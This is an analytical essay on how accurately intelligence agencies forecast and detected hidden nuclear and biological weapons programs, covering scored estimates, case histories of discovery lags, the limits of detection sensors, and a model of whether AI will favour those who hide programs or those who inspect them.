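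Insiders will bet only if they want the money enough to risk exposure, and a large bet moves the price against them. A careful conspirator would forbid betting or place decoy bets. The market must also have a contract on the right event. Traders can bet on a famous president's downfall, but if no outsider suspects that an undeclared data center exists, there is no contract on it for its engineers to bet on.

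## Scored intelligence estimates on nuclear programs

Nuclear weapons programs are among the most carefully hidden government activities, and American intelligence agencies have recorded predictions about them since the 1950s. Many of those predictions are now public, as is much of what the governments they concerned were doing at the time. Scholars can therefore measure how accurately analysts with secret sources predicted the actions of states that had something to hide, which forecasting contests rarely allow.

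American intelligence agencies have left the scoring of their estimates to outsiders. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) point out in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that the agencies have never systematically measured how often their estimates are right. The agencies grade reports for craftsmanship and hold post-mortems on conspicuous errors, but neither practice shows how often an ordinary estimate is correct.

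### From words to probabilities

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored estimates from 1957 to 1966 about which countries would try to acquire nuclear weapons. He treated each statement about a country as a separate forecast and assigned it a probability based on its wording. He then compared the forecasts with a list, compiled by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, of the states that pursued nuclear weapons and when. A forecast counted as correct if its probability was above 50 percent and the country pursued nuclear weapons within the stated period, usually ten years, or if its probability was below 50 percent and the country didn't.

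Turning the wording of intelligence reports into probabilities involves some guesswork, as it did for the five readers in Stastny and Lehner's study. Deciding what really happened can be just as hard. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) warn in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that the start and completion dates of nuclear programs are ambiguous, and that researchers seldom check whether choosing different dates would change their results.

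In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts thought there was a "better than even" chance that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that published ten years of these estimates, India took almost ten years to make that decision. But Lavoy (2004) writes in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* that by 1966 India had been running a covert bomb program for over a decade. The analysts expected the decision too soon by the Archive's account, but were years late by Lavoy's.

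Miller's main result changed little when he used Philipp Bleek's list instead. The share of correct judgments fell from 78 to 75 percent.

### Fewer false alarms after 1958

The analysts were right in 156 of 199 testable judgments. Their accuracy rose from 49 percent (21 of 43) in 1957 and 1958 to 87 percent (135 of 156) from 1960 to 1966.

Their calibration improved as much. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, judgments stated as certain were correct in 6 of 14 cases (43 percent) in the first period and 29 of 31 (94 percent) in the second. Judgments that Miller put at 75 percent were correct 35 percent of the time in the first period and 76 percent in the second. Some of these were judgments that a country would not seek weapons. The early analysts were even more overconfident than the present-day officials surveyed for *The World Is More Uncertain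 Than You Think*, who were wrong about a quarter of the time when they were certain.

The calibration figures give an average Brier score of 0.38 for 1957–58, much worse than the 0.25 for a constant answer of 50 percent, and 0.12 for 1960–66. Miller's own comparison covers the countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958. For those countries, the analysts scored 0.520 in the first period and 0.065 in the second. A forecast that gave every country the base rate for its period would have scored 0.243 and 0.230. Nobody in 1957 could have known the base rate for the next ten years, but the analysts' 0.520 was also much worse than the 0.25 for a constant answer of 50 percent.

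Miller reports accuracy separately for predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons and predictions that it would not. Converting his percentages into counts makes it possible to work out recall and precision:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a weapons effort that were right | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Predictions of no weapons effort that were right | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
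| Precision | 44% | 84% |
| Recall | 78% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 72% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a predicted weapons effort | 1.1 | 9.6 |

In both periods, analysts caught a little over three-quarters of the cases in which a country sought nuclear weapons, so almost all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the late 1950s, a prediction that a country would seek the bomb was very weak evidence, because analysts made it almost as often about countries that did not. By the 1960s, the same prediction would have raised the probability that a country would seek the bomb from 10 percent to about 52 percent.

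The later analysts did more than switch from "yes" to "no". Always predicting "no" would have been right 58 percent of the time in the first period and 64 percent in the second. The early analysts did worse than that, and the later ones did much better.

Most of the early errors were about which countries would build nuclear weapons. In the 1957 estimate, analysts thought it nearly certain that more countries would obtain them over the next decade, and France, China and Israel did. But the analysts gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb, thought Sweden would probably build one, and did not know that France had already made its basic decisions.

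### Whether the analysts learned

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. In October 1958 the US Intelligence Board, which reviewed the estimates, held a post-mortem on that year's report and found that analysts were not getting the information they needed. The State Department passed the complaint to its embassies and asked for more reporting. Accuracy then rose by about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had marked as targets and by 14 for the rest, after controlling for other differences between countries. The smaller increase could be due to chance.

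Several other explanations for the rise in accuracy don't fit the dates well. President Kennedy treated the spread of nuclear weapons as a higher priority than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already reached 92 percent in the 1960 estimate, before Kennedy took office. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came in 1963, three years after that estimate. The board that supervised the estimates lost 5 of its 13 members between 1957 and 1958, but the number of original members stayed the same from 1958 to 1960, when accuracy rose most.

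Spy satellites are a more serious rival explanation for the improvement, because the United States introduced its Corona system in mid-1959. But Corona photographed programs in countries such as China, India and Israel, while most of the improvement concerned allies such as Italy and West Germany. Photographs also show buildings more readily than intentions. In Nye's terms, India's reactor was a secret, but its decision on whether to build a bomb was a mystery. Miller quotes the historian Jeffrey Richelson's remark that for years nobody, including the Indian government, could say whether India would build one.

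Miller also checked whether the later analysts were right for good reasons, and their success looks more like skill than luck. On West Germany, they correctly saw that doubts about American protection would tempt its leaders to consider nuclear weapons, and that fear of the Soviet response and opposition at home would restrain them. They left out American opposition until 1963 and probably overestimated the importance of treaty commitments. On Japan, they overestimated public opposition to the bomb but were right about its cost and the appeal of the American alliance.

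The evidence that analysts learned is good but not conclusive. The first period contains only two estimates, so one change in the prevailing mood could explain much of the difference. Analysts also had the most room to improve on the countries where they had done worst. In 1960 they could not have learned from the failure of ten-year forecasts made in 1957, because seven of the ten years were still to come, so if they learned, it was probably from discovering how little they knew.

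The improvement may also have been limited to this subject. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay on Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, calls the office's predictive record "decidedly mixed". But Miller found that the gain lasted for a while. In a similar estimate from 1974, 89 percent of the judgments were correct, with a Brier score of 0.118.

### American, British and German agencies compared

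Alex Bollfrass used government archives to compare how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his calculations, which he summarizes in Good Authority, American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, with the Americans slightly ahead. West and East German estimates were wrong half the time.

The gap was large for Israel. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence could tell the chancellor in 1974 only that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970. In 1985 it still had no proof that Israel possessed any bombs, and East German intelligence did worse.

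Most countries are not building a bomb in most years, so an analyst who always reported no weapons work would also score well. Unlike Miller, Bollfrass does not compare the agencies with such an analyst. But the continental services presumably faced similar questions, and their poor results suggest that the American and British record took some skill.

When the agencies erred, they usually underestimated a country's progress. Bollfrass finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. If the error rate was 8 percent, about 7 estimates in 100 were too low and fewer than 1 was too high. Successful concealment would produce this pattern, because analysts leave out plants they don't know about.

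Bollfrass also looked for features that made a program hard to judge:

- Larger and more complex programs produced more mistakes, as did those that generated nuclear energy. Collecting more information about them did not make up for it.
- Estimates were better where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had stricter rules. Inspectors who only check the accounts of declared sites still make secret work harder to hide.
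- Estimates were worse for programs that relied heavily on imports, although foreign purchases ought to leave a trail.

The result on size can be reconciled with Hansen's view that small programs are hard to see because they lack large sites. Finding a program is a different task from judging how far it has advanced. A big nuclear industry is easy to detect, but many of its facilities could serve either power stations or weapons, and analysts must work out what each is for.

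The result on imports is more surprising. One possible explanation is that analysts can know what a government has bought without knowing whether it can make the equipment work. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who found that secret suppliers often sell poor parts and that foreign help can slow a program down. Libya and Iraq received a lot of foreign help but failed to build nuclear weapons.

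Analysts also learned a good deal from diplomacy by studying which restrictions a government refused to accept, rather than simply believing its promises to stay non-nuclear. A refusal suggested which options the government wanted to keep, because accepting the restriction would have meant giving them up.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Montgomery and Adam Mount reach almost the opposite conclusion about the direction of error. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study they published in 2014, examines 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. According to Koch, Montgomery had by 2010 counted overestimates of capability in nine of the 16 cases.

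Their main explanation is political. Montgomery argues that estimates "track policy closely", so warnings become more alarming as relations with a country worsen. He therefore recommends separating intelligence work from policy-making.

Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a wider review of forecasts by governments and independent experts since the start of the Cold War, also found that most overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Independent experts overestimated it more than intelligence agencies did. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine nuclear-armed states today.

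Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates three things that analysts try to predict: what a government intends, how fast its program is advancing, and how many nuclear states there will be. Kennedy's number came from a secret study that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a month earlier. Lavoy reproduces McNamara's table, which kept capability and motivation apart. Some of its entries look like this beside the eventual outcome:

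| Country | Years to a first test, as of 1963 | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Operational weapon by May 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapon |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapon |

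China and Israel, which had the strongest motivation among these countries, were the first two to build weapons. By McNamara's figures, Canada could have tested a bomb sooner than Israel, but it had very little desire for one. The table was a fairly good guide to who would build nuclear weapons soon, but anyone who counted the countries able to build them would have predicted far too many. McNamara thought that eight new states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Two of the eight did, and India and South Africa followed later.

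Kennedy and McNamara both said "might", so Miller would have excluded their forecasts as too vague to score.

An estimate can also be right about a country's intentions but wrong about its capability. Lavoy writes that in 1966 American analysts correctly listed South Africa among the countries most likely to want nuclear weapons, but thought it would need substantial outside help. It built six largely on its own. In 2007, by contrast, the agencies greatly revised their view of Iran's intentions but hardly changed their assessment of what it could do, according to *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

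The direction of error in estimates of intentions depends on the period. False alarms outnumbered misses by 18 to 4 in Miller's first period, but misses outnumbered false alarms by 13 to 8 in his second. The agencies would therefore seem prone to exaggeration if judged only on the 1950s, and slightly complacent if judged only on the 1960s.

Almost everyone predicted too many nuclear states, but this may be partly because the forecasts prompted efforts to slow the spread. Kennedy pushed for a test ban and a shared NATO nuclear force partly because he feared his own forecast would come true, and most observers give the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the main credit for slowing the spread. If American pressure stopped West Germany from building a bomb, the analysts who predicted one may have been right about what would have happened without that pressure.

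The dispute over technical progress remains, however. Bollfrass and Montgomery give opposite answers on whether American agencies thought programs were further along than they were. They also disagree about individual countries. Montgomery lists North Korea among the overestimates, while Bollfrass writes that American intelligence underestimated North Korea's abilities.

Some of the difference probably comes from how they count. Bollfrass reports the share of estimates that were accurate, whereas Montgomery counts countries. Suppose analysts make 40 estimates of one program. Of these, 36 are right, 3 are too low, and 1 is far too high and leads to sanctions. Counting estimates gives three times as many underestimates as overestimates, but a historian who judges the case as a whole might well call it an overestimate.

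The two may also be measuring different errors. Analysts who say for twenty years that a country is five years from a bomb exaggerate its speed every time, but they could also have missed a secret plant during those years and underestimated what the country already had. Montgomery's count can also change as secrets come out. In 2010 he doubted that North Korea had a developed uranium-enrichment program, but in November of that year its government showed an enrichment plant to visiting American scientists.

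The early estimates of the Soviet program support Bollfrass. The Soviet Union had the bomb in 1949. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies had thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project, had expected it to take 20 years.

*Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019) assesses Cullen Nutt's theory of why the direction might change from one period to another. In the theory, an agency demands stronger proof if it has recently raised a disastrous false alarm and accepts weaker proof if it has recently missed something. After American intelligence wrongly reported weapons programs in Iraq, it was slow to conclude that Syria was building a reactor for a bomb. The Israelis, who had missed Libya's program, reached that conclusion sooner from much the same information. Vice President Dick Cheney pressed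 the American analysts on Syria without changing their judgment, which counts against Montgomery's claim that estimates follow policy.

Bakich finds the theory plausible but incomplete. The theory predicts that American intelligence, having missed the plot of 11 September 2001, would accept thin evidence of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but American analysts remained skeptical.

### What ten-year windows hide

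A correct judgment in Miller's data identifies an actor and an act, for example that India will seek nuclear weapons. A specific warning also needs a narrow time frame, because a ten-year window gives an official little help in deciding what to do this month.

Miller recorded whether each judgment specified a period narrower than ten years. With other differences held constant, the narrower judgments were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct. For the countries marked as intelligence targets, the gap was about 22 points. These figures don't cover periods of months or weeks, but they suggest that accuracy falls steeply as the time window shrinks. Miller left out estimates from 1982 and 1985 because they used five-year periods, so their scores would not have been comparable.

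The scores also leave out about a fifth of the judgments, which were too vague to test. An official could have read almost anything into them. If the analysts were vague when they were least sure, the scored judgments were the easier ones. The share of vague judgments was slightly higher in the 1950s than in the 1960s, so growing vagueness does not explain the improvement.

Many of the forecasts required little insight into hidden programs. About half of the judgments concern NATO members, Japan and Australia, including 20 each on West Germany and Japan, and most of these countries had no weapons program to hide. Repeated judgments about the same country are far from independent, since an analyst who was right about Italy in 1961 would probably be right again in 1963.

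The analysts did no worse on the more secretive countries. They were right in 38 of 47 judgments (81 percent) on China, India, Israel and South Africa, which all eventually built weapons, and in 54 of 75 (72 percent) on West Germany, Japan, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium. Concealment does not seem to have prevented sound ten-year forecasts of what the more secretive governments wanted. On South Africa, the analysts were right in only one of three judgments, but three are too few to mean much.

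The public record may overstate the analysts' accuracy where secrecy mattered most. When the National Security Archive published the estimates in 2005, the CIA had removed every reference to Israel from the 1960 estimate and was withholding almost half of the October 1964 estimate. Secret work that never came to light would also inflate the analysts' scores.

Scores from the 1960s may also not apply well to later programs. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow trained statistical models on one period of the nuclear age, tested them on others, and found that the factors behind the spread of nuclear weapons have changed. He argues that governments are now more likely to openly develop most of what they need for a weapon than to try to build one in secret. Analysts could then easily watch the facilities and still not know when, or whether, the government would decide to finish a weapon.

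## Case histories of hidden weapons programs

Analysts can be right about what a government wants over the next ten years yet know nothing about a factory it is already running. Histories of individual programs show how long such factories stayed secret and how outsiders found them. They also cover two searches for facilities that did not exist, and two countries whose nuclear ambitions were well known but whose tests still came as a surprise.

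### Years of hidden work

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists secretly turned to uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. They began with electromagnets in about 1982. In the summer of 1987, they started a second program using gas centrifuges, tubes that separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in those years but missed secret work at the same sites.

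Outsiders learned the scale of Iraq's nuclear weapons program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. Even these inspectors needed years to piece it together. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programs, defected. Inspectors then learned that Iraq had launched a crash effort to build a bomb after invading Kuwait in 1990.

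The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and in about 1973 set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on them. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Western governments learned the program's real size in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

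Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said it had roughly 30,000 staff. At the leak rate that Grimes derived from the NSA, a secret shared by that many people would have had a 16 percent chance of lasting 16 years. But the Soviet state punished leaks severely, and many of the staff may not have known what their work was for.

Iran's centrifuge program stayed hidden for almost as long. Iran later told the IAEA that it had received its first blueprints and components in 1987. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly named a site at Natanz, and six months later Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. According to Wood and colleagues, inspectors then found experiments Iran had never declared. American agencies may have been watching Natanz before the exiles named it, in which case the secret lasted less than 15 years.

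Western agencies found a second Iranian plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, much sooner. Iran was building it by about 2006. In September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short, vague letter about a new enrichment site, apparently because it had realized that foreign governments knew about it. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery, more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium.

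Iran's program remained partly hidden even after it was exposed. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* quotes a June 2024 joint statement in which France, Germany and Britain said that the IAEA didn't know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

### Khan's customers and a Syrian reactor

Iran's supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He used the designs to build an enrichment plant for Pakistan's first bomb, then sold parts and blueprints to other governments. Iraq turned down his offer because it feared a sting.

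Libya, which had revived its nuclear work around 1995, accepted. In 2000, according to Hansen, the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman to track and undermine Khan's black market. Information from him and his associates led to the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003, and two months later Libya publicly gave up its program. The CIA had therefore been collecting information on the network for about three years before the public learned of Libya's program.

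After missing Libya's purchases, Israeli intelligence reportedly reviewed all its information on nuclear activity in the region, which led it to a building in the Syrian desert. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a New York Times article, describes how the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, brought photographs of a reactor under construction to the White House in 2007. The reactor matched North Korea's at Yongbyon, and one picture showed the chief of North Korea's nuclear fuel production at the Syrian site. The Syrians had been building the reactor since about 2001, less than 100 miles from the Iraqi border, and American agencies had missed it. Israel bombed it in September 2007.

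North Korea was also pursuing centrifuges. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* repeats Khan's account that North Korean specialists studied the machines at his laboratory in 1993 and 1994. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, Froscher (2019), who worked on the problem at the CIA until 2006, traces how American agencies discovered the program. In 1999 the Department of Energy reported that North Korea was at the first stage of an enrichment program with Pakistani help, but the evidence consisted of scattered attempts to buy equipment. By November 2002 the CIA was confident enough to tell Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001 and was building a plant.

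The agencies knew about the program but did not find the enrichment plant before North Korea put it on display. On 12 November 2010 (the date given in *Centrifuges in North Korea Force a Recalculation of Iran's Nuclear Progress*, Henderson 2010), North Korean officials showed the complete plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. They had installed it between 2009 and the visit in an old building at Yongbyon, which American satellites photographed regularly.

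### Programs that were not there

Twelve years after the Gulf War, American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were meant for centrifuges and unsuitable for rockets. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for short-range rockets Iraq had already declared. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 settled the matter by majority vote, with one vote for each of roughly ten agencies. The CIA won with the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for developing American centrifuges, dissented along with the State Department. After the invasion of 2003, investigators concluded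 that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

At about the same time, North Korea was buying aluminum tubes for a centrifuge program that did exist. Both countries also built rockets, so analysts could not tell from the tubes alone whether either had a centrifuge program. For North Korea, they also had evidence of Pakistani help.

A few years earlier, US intelligence had raised a false alarm about North Korea. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactor, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it would keep building weapons whatever it signed. In 1998 his former agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a secret replacement for the facilities at Yongbyon. Arms Control Wonk (2014) suggests that the main evidence was that the engineering unit digging there had also worked at Yongbyon. After months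 of negotiations, North Korea admitted American inspectors in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. In May 1999 they found no reactor and concluded that the site was unsuitable for one.

Froscher's explanation is that people who firmly believe in hidden activity are likely to find some, even where there is none. The agency's general suspicion was correct, since North Korea was cheating by another route, but the agency could not use it to determine which underground site to inspect.

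### Known programs and missed dates

India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never hid its interest in the bomb. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for another test, which India called off after American diplomats protested. The protest also showed Indian officials how much the satellites could see. In March 1998 a party whose manifesto promised nuclear weapons took office, and on 11 May India carried out its first tests in 24 years. The US government learned of them from the Indian prime minister's public announcement. Anyone who had read the manifesto could have estimated the risk well, but US intelligence agencies gave no specific warning.

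China gave about an hour's notice of North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006. North Korea's advances in 2017 are harder to judge. WRAL reports that early that year, American agencies told the new Trump administration that North Korea would be unable to strike the continental United States with a nuclear missile until 2020, or perhaps 2022. In July North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile, in September it set off what was probably a hydrogen bomb, and in November it tested a missile that could reach all of the United States.

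Much earlier forecasts look more accurate. In 2000 the National Intelligence Council predicted that North Korea would most likely have such a weapon by 2015, and in early 2011 Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought it was within five years of firing a long-range missile. The newer evidence may have misled analysts. Seven of the eight intermediate-range missiles that North Korea tested in 2016 failed, but it was developing a better engine in a parallel program. Officials also admitted that they had expected North Korea to take about as long as other countries had during the Cold War.

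A spokesman for the director of national intelligence said it was "dead wrong" to suggest that the agencies hadn't seen the tests coming, and that North Korea's progress fell within their projections. His defense had some merit. North Korea had a missile with enough range, but it had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. Hecker thought that it needed at least two more years of testing, which would make 2020 a reasonable estimate for a reliable weapon. Even so, several former officials said they had expected a hydrogen bomb to be years away.

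### How long discovery took

The table leaves out North Korea's 2017 tests and the Indian case, because outsiders already knew of those programs, and the false alarms, because there was nothing to find. Each lag runs from the first known work on a program, or the start of construction for a single site, to the year outsiders confirmed or exposed it.

| Program or site | Start | Exposed | Lag in years | What exposed it |
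|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1987 | 2002 | 15 | An exile group |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspectors, after a lost war |
| North Korea's centrifuge program | 1993 | 2002 | 9 | Purchases abroad |
| Libya's centrifuge program | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Agents in the supply network and a seized cargo |
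| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs that Israeli intelligence obtained |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon | 2009 | 2010 | 1 | North Korea itself |

The median lag is 8.5 years overall, 9 years for the five programs and 3 years for the three single sites. The sites have shorter lags partly because nobody can find a building before construction begins, and partly because two of the three belonged to governments outsiders already suspected.

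The lags depend heavily on the choice of start date. The table uses early dates, several of which come from the people who hid the programs. Counting instead from the start of Iraq's centrifuge program (1987), Iran's first admitted tests with uranium gas (1999) and North Korea's first large purchases (2001) would shrink those three lags to 4, 3 and 1 years, and the median for all eight to 3.5 years. The end dates are also uncertain, because an agency may know about a program for years before anyone says so in public.

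### What broke secrecy

People with inside access exposed at least three of the eight programs: the Soviet program through a defector, Libya's through the Swiss agents, and probably Syria's reactor through whoever supplied the photographs. The Iranian exiles may also have had an inside source. Foreign purchases revealed North Korea's program and helped expose Libya's. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's, but only because Iraq's defeat in war gave them access it would never have granted otherwise.

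Intercepted messages probably helped in several cases. Defectors can publish memoirs, but agencies keep intercepts secret, so the public record may understate their role.

Satellite images were most useful where analysts already had a reason to look, although they did reveal North Korea's plutonium reactor in the early 1980s. By April 1984 the CIA was warning that the reactor could produce material for weapons once finished. At Yongbyon in 2010, analysts had regular images of the right site, but the images did not show what was inside a key building.

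Analysis of general risk alone exposed none of the eight programs. It helped most in Syria, where Israel searched again because it had come to think it had underestimated its neighbors. A similar suspicion produced a false alarm at Kumchang-ri. Even when the suspicion was right, someone still had to obtain a photograph, a shipping record or a confession.

### Why centrifuges are hard to find

R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at MIT, has studied why sensors help so little in finding centrifuge plants. In an article, Kemp, Wood and Glaser calculate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food-service business. The older gaseous-diffusion plants used around 10,000 watts per square meter, so their heat stood out. Centrifuge plants also leak so little gas that nobody can detect it from more than a few kilometers away. Inspectors might therefore use sensors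 to confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they can't use them to search a whole country for hidden plants.

Reactors are easier to find. As Kemp explained in MIT News' *Explained*, they produce a lot of heat and tend to leak traces of radioactive gas. These signs appear only once a reactor is running, though, and Syria's never ran. Kemp would like to place cheap sensors around a country to pick up the dust that forms when gas escapes from an enrichment plant. But in his review of the field, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), he wrote that nobody had yet deployed a robust system, and that he expected long-term verification to need other methods because countermeasures are often simple.

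Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of centrifuge programs in twenty countries that almost any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. A government that did so would leave no trail of purchases like the ones that exposed Libya and North Korea. He would therefore put more effort into changing what governments want.

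However, he says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must still know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were poor at it. Enriching uranium also takes many people and a long time, which gives spies a chance to detect it. So the detection methods that worked in the past may keep working, but a small, competent program that buys nothing abroad would be harder to find than most of those in the table.

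### Two verdicts on American intelligence

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, spent three years studying how to detect nuclear weapons programs. Its *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) concludes that tools designed for checking treaties are inadequate for finding small or new programs. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* quotes a harsher line, that the means of finding undeclared facilities and covert operations are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist." The board expected satellite photographs to be of limited use in future and wanted agencies to look for signs of nuclear work in the communications of scientists and engineers.

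This is a judgment by well-informed people, not a measurement, but it fits the table. It fits less well with another of the board's claims, that potential nuclear states were emerging in numbers not seen since the early Cold War. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) found many of the board's concerns still relevant seven years later, but noted that the feared cascade of new nuclear states had not happened.

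The same study describes how slowly the government responded. Congress asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs much of the research on detection, for a detailed monitoring plan. Congress first received a two-page plan and then a four-page one. A longer version in 2018 left out future costs.

Sokolski (2018) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*. His Nonproliferation Policy Education Center brought together more than 50 officials, intelligence officers and scholars to examine eight cases, including Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. They found that when the US government failed to act against a nuclear program, late intelligence was rarely the reason. Officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's program but cared more about other goals. When the White House wanted to act, as it did against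 South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, early intelligence was good enough to act on.

Sokolski's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that late intelligence is rarely to blame for inaction. He reports that officials ignored or played down good intelligence at least half the time, but he would need to count how many cases of inaction began with late intelligence. The project also produced no histories of Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea, where outsiders were most surprised. In a footnote, he concedes that the agencies missed the early construction of Syria's reactor and South Africa's preparation of a test site in 1977.

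The board and Sokolski were mostly answering different questions. The board asked whether agencies could find a facility they did not know about, and Sokolski asked whether presidents act on what they are told. The nuclear cases in the table partly support both views. Iraq, Libya and Syria lost their programs before or soon after full exposure, so earlier discovery might have ended them sooner, but Iran and North Korea kept theirs after being exposed.

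### Failures are easier to study

Bollfrass observed that inquiries expose intelligence failures. Successes usually stay classified for longer because describing one can expose the source behind it. Six of Sokolski's eight histories were still awaiting security review in 2019, even though historians had written them from open sources. The Swiss government destroyed the electronic files of the CIA's Swiss agents in 2007.

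A table of famous cases therefore overrepresents long detection lags. South Korea and Taiwan decided to pursue nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, and Froscher writes that the United States found out early and quickly shut both efforts down. If each took two years to find, adding them would lower the median from 8.5 years to 7. Including programs that are still hidden would raise it again.

The record of how hidden programs were discovered has the same problem, because an agency that catches a program by tapping a telephone has good reason to keep quiet and go on listening.

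### Will AI help the hiders or the inspectors?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) simulate a ten-year race between technologies that help governments hide nuclear programs and those that help others find them. They expect AI to favor hiding at first. Companies are quickly improving general-purpose models for commercial reasons, and these models may replace some of the experts a weapons program needs. But detection usually improves in steps after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's program led to stronger inspection rules.

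The model gives each side a score. The hiders' score, $P$, starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detectors' score, $D$, starts at 50 and gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance that outsiders detect a covert attempt depends on the gap:

$$q = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{0.4\,(P - D)}}$$

$q$ is close to 1 when the hiders are far behind and falls to a minimum of 0.1 when they are far ahead. Allison and Herzog assume that governments make an average of one covert attempt every twenty years, and add up the attempts that escape detection.

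They vary how fast AI improves the hiders' score. They also test a crash program of larger detector upgrades (12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6) and an opportunistic version, in which the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once the hiders are far ahead. The figures below are expected undetected attempts over ten years, except for the second column, which follows from their formulas.

| AI progress | Year hiders pull ahead | Basic case | Larger upgrades | Opportunism | Both |
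|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (hiding score at first doubles in 3 years) | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (7 months) | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 attempts means a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt, and 1.44 means 76 percent. Better detectors almost eliminate the risk if AI progress is slow, but in the basic case they barely reduce it if progress is very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that if progress is very fast, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb.

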